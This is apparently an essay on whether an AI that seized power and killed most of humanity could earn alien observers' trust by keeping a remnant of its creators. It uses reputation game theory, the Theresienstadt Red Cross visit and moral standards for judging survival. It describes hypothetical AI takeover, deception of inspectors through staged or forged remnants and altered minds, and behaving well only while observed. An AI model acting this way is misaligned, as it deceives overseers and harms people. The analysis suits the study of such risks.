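The same reasoning applies to a reputation for kindness. Suppose visitors come to the AI one at a time, and each knows how the AI treated the earlier ones. A visitor gains 1 from an honest deal, loses 1 if the AI cheats, and gets 0 by staying away. A benevolent agent never cheats. A calculating agent would certainly cheat the last visitor, so that visitor should deal only if the probability that the AI is benevolent is at least 1/2. The second-last visitor needs a probability of only 1/4, because a calculating agent may behave well to get the last deal. The required probability halves again for each additional visitor still to come.

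At the 0.9 per cent in the table, an observer can expect to gain from a deal if six more visitors will come after it. If seven more will come, the observer can count on even a calculating agent to deal honestly. So the AI only has to leave observers a small chance that it is benevolent.

Even a 0.9 per cent chance of benevolence may be too high for an AI that has deliberately killed almost 7 billion people. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a monopolist that gives in once has shown that it does not enjoy fighting, and nothing it does later can make that uncertain again. Similarly, an observer who learns that the AI chose to kill most of humanity should put the chance of benevolence at zero. The AI could still have a reputation for something less, such as never killing anyone once it has won. The settlement would be evidence of that, since the AI could have killed the settlers at any time after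 the takeover and didn't.

Good conduct becomes less reliable as fewer observers are left to arrive. Milgrom and Roberts find that the firm in their model becomes willing to share a market only when few markets remain. An AI that believes no more observers will arrive has no reputational reason to keep the settlers. It may eventually conclude this, as the expansion of the universe puts more and more strangers permanently out of range. If it can never tell which visitor will be the last, Selten's argument has no last town to start from. But Milgrom and Roberts show that when the game has no end, too many patterns of behaviour are stable for the theory to predict which one the players will follow.

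Long gaps between observers weaken the incentive to protect a reputation as much as an approaching end does. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it and the shorter the wait between uses. In one version of Kreps and Wilson's model, keeping a rival out is worth twice what the monopolist loses by fighting, and a monopolist gives in to the first rival if it values the next encounter at less than a third of the present one. If encounters with aliens are 200 million years apart, an AI would be this impatient if it discounted the future by just over half a millionth of one per cent a year. Rivals on Earth and the AI's own successors give it much more frequent reasons to behave than aliens do.

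An AI may also behave well for a long time and then betray someone when it stands to gain enough. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a partner with unknown motives. The partner can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it builds a record of being accurate and useful, and in some circumstances does best to exploit the trust this earns. Sparing the settlement of 10,000 people is about the smallest sacrifice an AI could make, so even a long record of doing so is poor evidence of what the AI would do if it had a chance to take the observer's galaxies.

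### Sincere and instrumental benevolence

Turchin, addressing the AI itself, makes a similar distinction between general and instrumental benevolence. General benevolence is something like unconditional love for all beings, and it includes not killing one's creators. It is more reliable than instrumental benevolence, which an AI shows to observers for practical reasons and stops showing once nobody is there to control it.

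Yet most of his message urges misaligned AIs to imitate benevolence for instrumental reasons. This makes sense for humanity, because people lose nothing if the benevolence they live under is a perfect imitation that lasts forever. An observer, however, would be dealing with a calculating agent that has learned exactly what a benevolent one would do.

Turchin also counts cooperative decision theories as forms of general benevolence, which stretches the word but identifies an important exception. An AI that follows an updateless theory might spare its creators because it wants similar AIs elsewhere to spare theirs. It is still calculating, since it cares about its creators only as a means, but its reason for sparing them remains after the last observer leaves. A visitor would have difficulty distinguishing this AI from one that will stop sparing its creators once it is alone, because the two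 behave alike while anyone is watching.

### Paying for conduct instead of character

The best answer to these objections is that observers may not need to know what kind of agent they have met. They could base their response on conduct, with a rule that rewards any AI whose creators are alive and well. The proposed radio message to aliens contains a rule like this.

Spence's employer has a problem only because he sets the wage before he knows how much the worker will produce. A factory that pays for each finished shirt doesn't need to know its workers' education. Likewise, an observer who wants creators to survive can reward agents whose creators survive. Calculating agents that copy benevolent ones are then doing what the observer wants, and pooling is the aim of the rule. Matolcsi's simulators reward AIs on this basis.

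Such a rule could protect far more people than a reputation for benevolence would. Suppose the observer gives the AI an amount equal to 1 per cent of its resources if everyone is alive, and proportionately less if fewer are. If 10,000 people out of 8 billion survived, the AI would receive about one part in 80 million. Sheltering everyone would use under two parts in 100 billion of its resources and earn it the full 1 per cent. Even with one chance in a million of meeting such an observer, the AI would gain hundreds of times more on average than it lost. At those odds, the rule would fail to protect everyone during the takeover itself if sparing them lowered the AI's chance of winning by more than about one in 100 million.

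The timing of the reward also matters, because a calculating agent that receives all of it at first contact has no further reason to keep its creators. If the observer gives the reward in instalments, and stops if the creators come to harm, the AI always has future instalments to lose. These can be very small, since maintaining people takes almost no resources once they are in their shelters.

It is less obvious why an observer would reward the AI at all. By the time aliens meet the AI, it has already spared or killed its creators, and a reward cannot change that. Aliens who care about the survivors have a reason to give the reward in instalments, since this protects the people still alive. Aliens who only want young AIs elsewhere to behave well are in the position of Selten's monopolist, which takes a loss each time it carries out its policy and finds this worthwhile only if somebody later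 takes notice. They will give the reward if they expect many more AIs to hear of it. If this is the last AI they will meet, they do better to keep their resources, and an AI that foresees this has no reason to earn the reward.

A rule about conduct also covers only the conduct it describes. A calculating agent will satisfy its wording with as little effort as it can, while a benevolent agent would look after its creators even in situations nobody foresaw. Turchin declines to give the AI a precise definition of benevolence because he fears that any definition would have disastrous gaps. In his hints about a minimally acceptable world, he asks the AI not to cheat by lawyering, which a benevolent agent would not do anyway. A calculating agent would ignore the request unless somebody enforced it.

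An observer worried about its own safety can't ignore the AI's character entirely, because it wants to know how the AI will behave if the balance of power changes. But it can learn from good conduct under a known rule that the AI responds to incentives. That is useful to a strong observer, which can offer incentives of its own. A weak observer has little to offer, so it has the most reason to want a neighbour that is kind even without incentives.

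A rule that rewards an AI for treating its creators well is worth having only if the observer can check that the creators are alive and well, since a convincing forgery would earn the AI the same reward. For an observer who rewards results, this check matters much more than the AI's motive. Whether kindness done for a reward is good treatment is a separate moral question.

### Whether greater generosity would be convincing

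Proponents of preserving an AI's creators concede that a very small sacrifice is a weak signal. They compare the AI to a philanthropist who spends a tiny fraction of a fortune on a good reputation, and suggest that an AI could give stronger evidence that it is trustworthy by being much more generous to its creators.

Under Spence's condition, if a good reputation is worth 1 per cent of the AI's resources and an observer is certain to come, only a gift of more than 1 per cent would deter a calculating agent. In the domains that Hanson and colleagues predict, that means more than 1,000 galaxies at the lower end and more than 300,000 at the upper. In Spence's example, a lender can learn something from an applicant's owning a house, because hardly anyone would buy a house just to get a loan. An AI that gave its creators more than any reputation could be worth to it would be convincing for the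 same reason.

A calculating agent would never make a gift that lost it more than it gained. A benevolent agent might, and would probably do so without observers in mind. Great generosity could therefore help an observer recognise a benevolent AI, but this gives a misaligned AI no extra reason to be generous. People under a misaligned AI could expect only gifts too small to prove anything about its motives.

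Using fewer resources than this would also be ineffective. Suppose that 94 per cent of benevolent agents keep everyone alive, 5 per cent of calculating agents do, and no reckless ones do. With the same starting beliefs as before, an observer who finds everyone alive should put the chance that the agent is benevolent at about 76 per cent. Calculating agents would notice how much trust this earns, and keeping everyone alive takes so few resources that those which can still do it have little reason not to. If 90 per cent of calculating agents kept everyone alive, the chance would fall to about 15 per cent.

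A moderately large gift could still reveal how much the AI values its reputation. Suppose some calculating agents are patient and expect a long future of dealings, so they value a good name at 1 per cent of their resources, while impatient ones value it at only a millionth. Giving away one part in 100,000 of their resources would then be worthwhile only for the patient agents. By making such a gift, the AI would show that it has a lot to lose from a bad record, which is much of what a trading partner needs to know. In Spence's job-market model, requiring more education than is needed to sort the workers is pure waste. Here the excess would go to the creators, so an observer who cared about them might require as large a gift as patient AIs would accept. An AI that has to act millions of years before it meets anyone would have to guess the requirement.

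Another difficulty is that a giver can take back a gift to people who have no power. A worker can't get back the three years he spent at college once he has the job, but an AI that gives its creators 1,000 galaxies can take them back whenever it likes. It has definitely given up only the use it could have made of them so far. To give them away for good, it would have to bind itself and its successors, or make its creators strong enough to defend what they own. A calculating agent would have good reason to avoid making them that strong.

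The risk the AI accepts during the takeover is one sacrifice it cannot take back. If it lowered its chance of winning by 2 per cent to avoid killing people, it gave up 2 per cent of everything it could expect to own, which is more than it could gain from a reputation worth 1 per cent. An observer who could reconstruct how dangerous humanity had been would then have real evidence of benevolence. In the worked case, the almost 7 billion deaths are evidence that the AI was unwilling to take such a risk, unless it could not have saved those people, and whatever it later builds for the 10,000 survivors does not change that.

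## Telling a real remnant from a staged one

An observer that wants to reward an AI for keeping its creators alive has to rely on evidence the AI controls, unless it can inspect the AI's mind. The AI chose who lives in the settlement, built the simulated town and looked after the archive. If the observer and the AI meet after the AI has travelled for 200 million years at 90% of the speed of light, an inspector would need at least 180 million years to reach Earth, and a report would take another 180 million years to come back. The observer would probably ask the AI to bring some humans to the border instead, and the AI would choose which ones.

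Proponents of preserving progenitors admit they have no strong way to tell a real remnant from a staged one. One repeats a friend's worry that people might be "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". Nerve-stapling comes from a 1999 computer game, in which rulers use it to end riots. An AI could stage a remnant by altering people so that they seem content. It could also invent the evidence with no humans left, recreate humans after exterminating them, treat a few people well to hide what happened to the rest, or simulate people and edit their memories.

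### Invented evidence

The simplest forgery is films of a happy town, with matching letters and census tables. It works only on an observer who never asks to meet anybody. A visitor who meets living people can take blood samples, ask unexpected questions, and stay for years to see whether they age.

Stored scans are harder to fake than films because people remember one another. Suppose each person knows 400 others and the AI has scanned a random eighth of humanity, as in the worked case. About 50 of each scanned person's acquaintances should then also be in the archive, with their own memories of the same weddings and quarrels. A billion scans would contain about 25 billion pairs of people who know each other, and an AI that invented the scans one at a time would leave many contradictions between their memories.

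The AI could avoid the contradictions by simulating a whole society and storing the minds at the end. Their memories would agree because these people really had lived through the same events in the simulation. Running them, or talking to them for years, would not expose the forgery. An observer would need evidence that left Earth before the takeover. The 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence suggests that aliens may have picked up our radio signals or may be watching Earth already. But the AI has copies of most of what humanity broadcast and could build its false history around them. Alien telescope observations would be harder to match because the AI wouldn't know what they had recorded.

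### Humans recreated after an extermination

Turchin asks about an AI that kills people but keeps their scans. Such an AI could later rebuild those people, or grow new ones from genetic data alone, and pass them off as survivors.

An observer could first restart some of the stored people and ask what they last remember. People who agreed to a scan should remember agreeing to it. If a billion people all last remember the same terrible week, the observer can guess how they died. The AI could delete that week from every scan, but then everyone's memories would end on an ordinary day and nobody would remember agreeing to be scanned, so the AI would have to write a billion false memories. Living people's memories are less informative. People the AI grew from genetic data remember nothing from before the takeover, but neither does the fortieth generation of a genuine settlement. The AI could supply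 either group with old graves, worn buildings and family stories.

Their genes allow a physical check. Biologists often measure a population's genetic variety by its heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random, differ. Some variants are lost in every generation because, by luck, nobody passes them on. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* gives the share of heterozygosity that a population of constant size *N* still has after *t* generations:

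(1 − 1/(2*N*))ᵗ.

Strictly, *N* is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than a headcount because some people have many children and others have none. Over 40 generations, or about a thousand years, a population of 10,000 loses 0.2 per cent of its heterozygosity, while one of 50 loses about a third. If a visitor finds 10,000 people who lack a third of humanity's heterozygosity, those people cannot descend from a settlement that stayed that size throughout.

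A forger could do better by breeding the survivors quickly. If 50 survivors double their number in each generation until they reach 10,000, they lose only about 2 per cent of their heterozygosity, which a visitor could easily miss. Rare variants are more revealing. A variant with frequency *x* has a probability of (1 − *x*)²ᴺ of disappearing in a generation of *N* people. If one gene copy in a thousand carries the variant, a generation of 50 people has about a 90 per cent chance of losing it, while a generation of 10,000 almost never does.

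The two measures can therefore fall by very different amounts. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* simulated a herd of 10,000 guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, and cut it to 15 animals to imitate the founding of a real island herd. The average number of variants per gene fell by about 29 per cent, but heterozygosity fell by only 3.5 per cent. Biologists use this mismatch to detect past population collapses, so an observer could notice that too many rare variants were missing without knowing how varied humanity used to be.

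This genetic check catches only a forger who has to breed from a few survivors. An AI that can write genomes can give 10,000 embryos the right mixture of common and rare variants, copied from people it sequenced before killing them. The check also becomes less useful over time, because even a genuine settlement of 10,000 loses half its original genetic variety in about 350,000 years, and new mutations gradually replace what it loses. After 200 million years, the settlers' genes would look much the same whether they had 10,000 ancestors or 50. So the check is useful to a rival or an early visitor, but not to the aliens at the border.

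### Altered people and edited simulations

If the AI has altered real people to seem content, their bodies and family histories are genuine and only their opinions are false. Interviewing more of them doesn't help, because the AI has altered them all in the same way. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their informed consent to make them approve of it. An observer using that definition would want to detect the change, whether or not the resulting contentment has any value to the people who feel it.

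The archive is most useful here because it contains people the AI may not have altered. An observer could restart some of them on its own computers, show them the settlement and ask whether they would live there. It could also compare the settlers' brains with the scans. If the AI has altered the scans to match, the settlers' behavior may still offer clues. Over a thousand years, an ordinary town of 10,000 people has strikes, feuds, lawsuits and some residents who hate whoever is in charge. A settlement without any of these would be suspicious, though a careful forger would let some people complain.

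In the simulated town, the AI can control the interview. It can run the conversation in advance, discard every copy that complains, and introduce the visitor to one that does not. If only one copy in a million would keep quiet, the AI would need a million attempts on average, and nobody in the town would notice them.

An observer can prevent this by running the scans itself and choosing them at random. If the AI has edited 1 per cent of the billion scans and the observer can always recognise an edited mind, running 300 scans gives the observer a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one edited mind. If it recognises only one edited mind in a hundred, it needs to run about 30,000 scans for the same chance. A civilisation that can run minds could easily run either number.

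But sampling works only on people who are in the archive. The AI doesn't have to edit the memories of witnesses it never scanned, and in the worked example it left out almost 7 billion people. It can be truthful about everyone it shows and still deceive the observer about the rest.

### The Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt

On 23 June 1944, three foreign delegates spent about eight hours in Theresienstadt, or Terezín, a fortress town in German-occupied Bohemia where the SS held deported Jews. One was Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor working for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The others were Frants Hvass from the Danish Foreign Ministry and Juel Henningsen from the Danish Red Cross.

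The Danish Red Cross had asked to see 466 Danish Jews whom the Germans had deported to the ghetto. Holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* describes how the SS first made the prisoners transform the town. They mended roads, laid a lawn and planted rose bushes in a square that Jews had been forbidden to enter. The town gained shops, cafés, a bandstand and a playground, as well as a bank that issued worthless money and a school that never held a lesson. Indoors, the prisoners worked mainly on ground-floor rooms that the delegates would walk past.

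The SS also controlled which prisoners the visitors would see. According to *Theresienstadt*, an encyclopedia article from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the SS deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May to make the ghetto less crowded. On the day of the visit, it ordered the remaining prisoners to wear their best clothes and forbade war veterans and disabled people from going into the street.

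Officials had checked the whole route several times beforehand, and SS officers accompanied the delegates along it. Paul Eppstein, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, had to play the mayor. He had a bruise under one eye when he welcomed the delegates, and he gave them false figures for deaths and food rations. They saw a trial for theft, a football match and a children's opera, which all seemed to be happening by chance. According to Holocaust.cz, they could talk to Danish prisoners but hardly to anyone else. The ICRC itself now describes the visit as carefully orchestrated and says that Rossel had no opportunity to talk with the Jewish people there.

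None of the three reports exposed the deception. The two Danes expressed sympathy for the prisoners and were cautious in their claims. Rossel wrote that the SS let the Jews run their own administration as they saw fit, and that people who entered Theresienstadt were not normally sent anywhere else, but that autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 prisoners from the camp to Auschwitz.

Historians disagree about whether Rossel believed what he saw. USHMM holds that the inspectors were deceived, partly because they had expected people starving in the streets, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland. Palmieri (2026) argues in *What did he really see?* that Rossel did not believe it. The German authorities had postponed the visit five times, and Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report, for instance that the ghetto had food that was unavailable in Prague. In one of his 38 photographs,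 many people at an open-air concert are looking at the camera instead of the orchestra.

This is a lot to infer from tone and one photograph, and Rossel still refused to retract his report when a film-maker interviewed him in 1979. But even if Palmieri is right, Rossel's doubts were of little use to anyone who read the report. He followed the format he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps, which mostly describes what the delegate was shown. The authorities at those camps also knew in advance that he was coming, but private interviews with prisoners were normally a condition of the visit. At Theresienstadt he was refused such interviews. This was some of the best evidence he had, and the report could have put it first.

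The delegates saw real people in a real town. They could have confirmed every name and examined every building without learning what had happened to the thousands who had left. Evidence from outside the town would have helped. A week before the visit, the BBC had reported the murder at Birkenau of 4,000 Jews from Theresienstadt. Rossel could not later explain to an ICRC colleague why some 30,000 people were missing from the organisation's own figures.

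A visitor to the settlement in the worked case could make the same mistake even if its 10,000 people were genuine survivors. If the AI had chosen them at random from 8 billion people, the first generation would be good witnesses. A settler who once knew 400 people would have about one chance in 2,000 of finding any of them in the settlement, so almost all the settlers could tell the visitor about friends who had vanished. An AI that wanted to deceive the visitor would do better to choose a single remote community, whose members still had one another and had seen little of the takeover. Later generations would know only what their parents and the AI had taught them. The visitor would need to find out how many people there used to be, perhaps from the ruins of their cities, and ask the AI to explain the difference. The AI could still blame a war or a plague that it claimed happened before it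 took power.

### When honesty pays

Whether the AI would bother to stage anything depends on what it would save. As before, *p* is the chance that an observer turns up with a reward, *V*, for an AI that kept its creators. Let *d* now be the chance that this observer recognises a forgery, in which case the AI gets no reward and loses a further amount, *L*, perhaps because the observer attacks it or refuses to trade. If a real remnant uses a share *c* of the AI's resources and a forgery uses *f*, honesty earns it *p* × *V* − *c* on average. Forgery earns it *p* × ((1 − *d*) × *V* − *d* × *L*) − *f*. Honesty is therefore better when

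*p* × *d* × (*V* + *L*) > *c* − *f*.

The right-hand side is what the forger saves by faking. On the left, *V* and *L* appear together because a forger whom the observer catches loses the reward and also incurs the penalty.

Suppose that the chance of meeting the observer is one in a million, the reward is a thousandth of the AI's domain, and forgery uses no resources at all, which is the best case for the forger. With the earlier estimates of delay, these are the chances of detection at which honesty starts to pay:

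| What the AI would otherwise have to keep | Saving from faking it | With no penalty | With a penalty as large as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people in a settlement | 2 parts in 100 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Everyone in shelters | 2 parts in 100 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Earth intact | 2 to 6 parts in 10 billion | 20 to 60 per cent | 10 to 30 per cent |

Faking the settlement saves so little that even a very poor inspector would deter it. Proponents of preserving progenitors suggest that faking our well-being would even use more resources than keeping us well. That may be true of 10,000 people, but it is less convincing for all of humanity or an intact Earth, because an AI that fakes these avoids the early delay, which is by far the largest part of what it would otherwise give up. If the observer would take a tenth of the AI's domain as a penalty for lying,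 a detection chance of less than 1 per cent would be enough to protect even an intact Earth.

The condition fails badly if killing people would help the AI take over. If extermination raises its chance of winning by one in a million, killing everyone and forging a remnant afterward gains it, on average, a millionth of everything it could own. If its chance of meeting the observer is also one in a million, the AI would do better to forge the remnant even if the observer were certain to detect the forgery, unless the penalty took almost everything it owned.

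An AI that has already exterminated humanity can no longer choose the honest option in the table. It can confess and accept some punishment, *K*, or forge a remnant and risk a larger one, *K* + *E*. If forging uses almost no resources, confession is better only when *d* × *E* exceeds (1 − *d*) × (*V* + *K*). With an even chance of detection, the extra punishment for lying, *E*, would have to exceed the reward, *V*, and the punishment for killing, *K*, combined. An observer that already punishes extermination as severely as it can cannot add a punishment for lying, so it should expect such an AI to lie.

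When *d* is close to zero, even a small saving makes forgery worthwhile. Take again the population in which calculating agents outnumber benevolent ones by six to one. If every calculating agent forges a remnant that observers cannot tell from a real one, only one remnant in seven is genuine. Suppose an observer gains 1 by rewarding a genuine keeper and loses 1 by rewarding a forger. If it rewarded everybody, it would lose about 0.7 per reward on average, so it rewards nobody, including the benevolent agents.

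Once observers stop rewarding remnants, calculating agents have no reason to forge them, so only genuine ones are left. Observers would then gain by rewarding remnants again, which would bring the forgers back. In equilibrium, forgers are exactly as common as benevolent agents, and rewards are so rare that forging is barely worthwhile. Suppose a forgery uses one part in a thousand trillion of an AI's resources, and the expected reward would be a billionth of them if observers rewarded every remnant. Observers would then reward only one AI in a million. Real remnants are rewarded less often when forging is easier. A calculating agent would then not keep real people for show, since that uses more resources than forging them.

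### Inspections the AI cannot prepare for

Observers can raise *d* by arriving without warning, so that the AI has to maintain the display all the time. If the display consists of real people, they benefit. A survivor quoted by USHMM remembered the summer of 1944 as "the best time we had in Terezín", because the preparations had improved conditions for those still there, though the improvements lasted only as long as the Germans had a use for them.

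A surprise visit to a superintelligence would be hard to arrange. If a ship sets out from 100 light years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the AI can see it leave 11 years before it arrives. A hidden observer would do better, but only if the AI could not work out that it was being observed. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes remarked during a test that it seemed to be being tested. An AI that can tell when it is being observed may behave differently at other times, so its good conduct under observation is weaker evidence.

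The AI could make checking easier by giving up some control over the remnant. Proponents of preserving progenitors expect an honest AI to welcome outside observers and leave durable records, since it gains from being believed. It could let visitors live in the settlement permanently, or let them choose settlers at random and take those who wish to leave. A settler who has lived for years beyond the AI's reach can speak more freely, though any deep changes to their brain would remain.

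An AI that refuses such an offer may still be honest, because it may fear that strangers would harm the settlers or use the visit to spy on it. If one honest AI in five would refuse, and every forger would, a refusal multiplies the odds of forgery by five. An observer who had thought honesty and forgery equally likely should then put the chance of forgery at about 83 per cent. A refusal would be weaker evidence if some forgers were confident enough to accept, and such forgers are most likely where superintelligences have had millions of years to practise.

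## Whether the treatment would count as good

Suppose the observer has established that the 10,000 settlers, the billion stored scans and the simulated town are all genuine, and the AI admits that nearly 7 billion other people are dead. The observer still has to decide whether this is good treatment, and the answer depends heavily on the standard used.

### Three standards

Turchin lists some hints about "minimal benevolence", meaning a world that is acceptable to live in but not the best possible. In such a world, the AI prevents human death and extinction, preserves civilisation, and makes it possible to cure ageing and disease. It also prevents unbearable suffering and does not rewrite anyone's mind against their will. Otherwise, people may do as they like. Most people alive today would agree that this world was benevolent and not hell, and other superintelligences would agree that it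 met the minimum.

The worked case fails the first of these hints for about 7 billion people. It passes the hint about extinction, and arguably the one about civilisation, if one small town can keep a civilisation going. The hint about majority approval is easy to abuse. If the voters are the 8 billion people alive at the takeover, the AI loses even if every settler and scanned person approves, because they make up only an eighth of the total. If the voters are whoever is alive when the observer arrives, the AI could win the unanimous approval of 10,000 contented settlers after killing the people who would have opposed it. Turchin presumably means the original 8 billion, since he also asks the AI not to cheat by lawyering.

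In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi instead varies the reward with how the AI treats humans. His simulators would give an AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone. He would reduce this in proportion to the number of people the AI kills during the takeover, but would still give two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also give two planets if it physically killed everyone but ran their uploads, provided that his superintelligent advisers assured him that uploads have experiences like those of physical people. He would add up to ten planets for improvements to Earth that he approves of and the inhabitants don't really mind. He would judge these improvements largely by what people in 2024 would have wanted.

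On this scale, the AI in the worked case earns two planets if the settlers are free. It earns nothing for the paused scans, because the offer covers only uploads that the AI runs, and it may earn nothing for the town either, since Matolcsi seems to have in mind an AI that uploads everybody. By killing almost everyone, the AI has therefore lost eight of the ten planets. But Matolcsi does not explain how the deduction for deaths fits with the minimum of two. If the reward falls in proportion to deaths until it reaches two planets, an AI that has already killed 80 per cent of humanity loses nothing more by killing nearly all of the remaining 1.6 billion. It would be much safer to announce a reward that falls evenly from ten planets to two, because every billion people spared would then be worth one planet, however many had already died.

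The two writers would also disagree about the settlement. If its people live to 80 on average, about 125 of them die each year, or 125,000 in a thousand years. Turchin's hints suggest that these deaths count against an AI that could have prevented them. The AI would lose nothing for them on Matolcsi's scale, where a cure for ageing would be an improvement that might earn a bonus. Matolcsi explains that his offer comes from the part of him that does not want his friends and their children killed, and that this part has little interest in the best possible future.

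Whether an AI treated humans well also depends on how much it could have given them at little loss to itself. Matolcsi proposes harsher terms for an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task, because it could hand the world back to humans and lose almost nothing. He would guarantee its survival if it builds a successor that shares human goals and gives that successor power. He would give it a 50 per cent chance if it merely leaves people safe and free, though the same conduct would earn a paperclip maximiser the full reward, and at most 25 per cent if it harms people needlessly. By this reasoning the AI in the worked case did badly, since sheltering everyone would have used few of its resources. Turchin calculates that an AI that controlled a galaxy could give humans the energy of 100,000 stars by setting aside a millionth of its resources.

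*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* has no scale for good treatment, but its definition of death works as a standard. Besides ordinary killing, the definition covers scanning people against their will, scanning people who object only to what happens to them afterward, and turning people into someone extremely different without their informed consent. By this definition, humanity would be extinct if an AI rewired all 10,000 settlers to approve of it and killed everyone else or scanned them against their will, even though people would still be living in the settlement.

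The definition is harder to apply to later generations. An AI that designed embryos to grow into contented adults would not have changed any existing person, so nobody would have an earlier self that could object. Turchin's hint about rewriting minds does not cover this case either.

### Who has survived

The number of survivors in the worked case depends on what one thinks of scans:

| Who counts as a survivor | Number | Share of the 8 billion |
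|---|---|---|
| Settlers only | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Settlers and people running in the town | 110,000 | About 1 in 73,000 |
| Settlers and everyone with a scan | 1,000,010,000 | 1 in 8 |

A patient under deep anaesthetic has no experiences, but nobody calls them dead, partly because we expect them to wake up. A paused scan is similar if somebody will eventually run it. So whether the billion scanned people have survived may depend on what happens after the observer leaves. If the observer expects one scan in a thousand ever to run, the expected number of survivors is about a million.

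Whether running a scan brings back the original person depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On one view, a person continues as long as somebody has their memories, character and plans, so an upload is the original person. On another, a person is a particular living body or brain, so the upload is a new individual with someone else's memories. The first view has a problem if the AI runs one scan twice, because the two resulting people soon have different experiences and cannot both be the single person who was scanned. Some philosophers reply that being the same person matters less than we suppose, and that it is enough if somebody carries on one's life in the right way.

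Matolcsi's condition about experience does not help settle whether a person has survived, because a new mind invented by the AI could have experiences just like ours. Greenblatt's definition makes the answer depend on what the person would accept. This seems a sensible rule for how to treat people who disagree about what counts as survival, though it is odd for the facts of survival to depend on a person's opinions.

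Greenblatt also excludes any humans that an AI simulates later who do not really derive from living people. An observer who wants to know what happened to the creators should likewise exclude a town of invented minds, however happy they are, because they are only substitutes for the creators. A town made from scans has a better claim to count, because each resident derives from one of the 8 billion living people.

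The same test is a problem for the settlement. Unless the AI cures ageing, all the original settlers will be dead in about a century. Later visitors will meet only their descendants, who did not create the AI or live through the takeover. The people who were scanned did live through it, at least until the scan. If an upload is the same person as the one scanned, the AI's only surviving creators after the first century will be in the archive and the town.

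It is also unclear who the creators are. If 100,000 people directly helped build the AI, a settlement of 10,000 people chosen at random would have only a 12 per cent chance of including any of them. Most writers on the subject count all of humanity as the creator, which makes some sense for an AI that learned from the writing of a great many people.

### Whether 10,000 good lives make up for the deaths

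Even if life in the settlement is excellent, someone who thinks in terms of rights will say that this does nothing for the dead. Each of them had a claim not to be killed, and the AI cannot meet that claim by being kind to somebody else. A court does not acquit a murderer because he fed his other prisoners well, though it might consider this in sentencing. The settlers have claims of their own, and a comfortable life meets only some of them. They should be able to govern themselves, refuse to meet visitors, and leave if anyone will take them. Scanned people would presumably have a claim over who may run them and for what purpose, and the AI ignores that claim if it sells copies.

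A welfare-based view, on which more good lives are better than fewer, allows some offsetting. If the people the AI killed would have lived another 40 years on average, about 320 billion years of human life were lost. The settlement produces 10,000 years of human life each year, so it would need 32 million years to make up the loss. If people in the town have lives as good as the settlers', the town and settlement together would need about 3 million years. If the town also runs a thousand times faster than ordinary life, it could make up the loss alone in 3,200 years.

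This arithmetic is too favorable to the AI, because it counts only the years that the dead had left and omits the lives of their descendants. Over the 200 million years before the AI meets aliens, a settlement of 10,000 produces 2 trillion years of life, while a population of 8 billion would have produced 800,000 times as many. That comparison is fairer, since the AI could have kept them all. On a view concerned with average welfare, the takeover is an improvement if the settlers are happier than most people were before it, and removing the least happy settlers would be a further improvement. Most people take this as a reason to reject the view.

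An observer who cares only about welfare would also give no special weight to an AI's creators. The AI could best satisfy such an observer by running as many blissful invented minds as possible, with no humans among them.

People with suffering-focused views, which give priority to preventing misery over creating happiness, would ask first how the 7 billion died, and then whether anyone is suffering now. Their concern would grow the longer the remnant lasts. At 125 births a year, some 25 billion people would live in the settlement before the aliens arrived. If one in a thousand suffered unbearably, that would be 25 million people, compared with none if the AI had left no one alive. A careful AI could probably bring the number close to zero, and would give up almost nothing to do so. The paused scans do not suffer, but they are dangerous because whoever obtains the archive can run any number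 of copies in any conditions.

A collector would be pleased with the worked case because it has a billion human minds in good order. The collector would not care whether the settlers are happy unless unhappiness spoiled the specimens. An AI could therefore earn a large reward from a collector for treatment that would count as bad on every other view here.

### Kindness for selfish reasons

Even if the AI had spared everyone, it would have done so for a reward. The usual comparison is Immanuel Kant's honest shopkeeper, who charges everybody a fair price because it is good for business. His customers have no complaint, but Kant gives him no moral credit. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people judge such cases, and the results matter most if the observers are humans or their descendants, as Matolcsi's simulators would be.

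People sometimes judge a selfish good deed more harshly than a selfish deed that does no good at all. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) asked 162 adults to rate the morality of a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace for several hours a week to win her affection. Some participants read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale, the man scored 4.75 for helping at the shelter and 5.62 at the coffee shop. A third group, who read both versions, rated him about equally moral in each and recognised that his work at the shelter did more good.

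The dislike can affect what people do. In Newman and Cain's second experiment, 93 participants chose between a fund-raiser who kept a share of the proceeds and one who charged a flat fee but raised less. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up $173,470 on average to avoid the profit-taking fund-raiser, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a company. Simulators with similar feelings might let some Earths go unsaved rather than reward a calculating AI for saving them.

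A third experiment, with 145 adults, concerned a department-store owner who spends millions to improve his company's reputation. He scored 5.70 if he gave the money to charity and 6.34 if he spent it on advertising, a marginally significant difference. But when Newman and Cain reminded participants that he could have chosen the other option, the order reversed, with 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising. They argue that a self-serving donation makes people think of a selfless one, so the donor looks bad by comparison, while advertising doesn't make people think of charity unless someone mentions it.

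These findings have replicated well. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the second and third experiments with 501 people chosen to resemble the US population. The store owner scored 5.28 for charity and 6.76 for advertising, a gap more than double the original, and the reminder again reversed the order. Participants also rated the donor more deceptive than the advertiser, by 5.06 to 3.36. The reminder lowered the donor's deceptiveness score to 4.34 but did not reverse that result.

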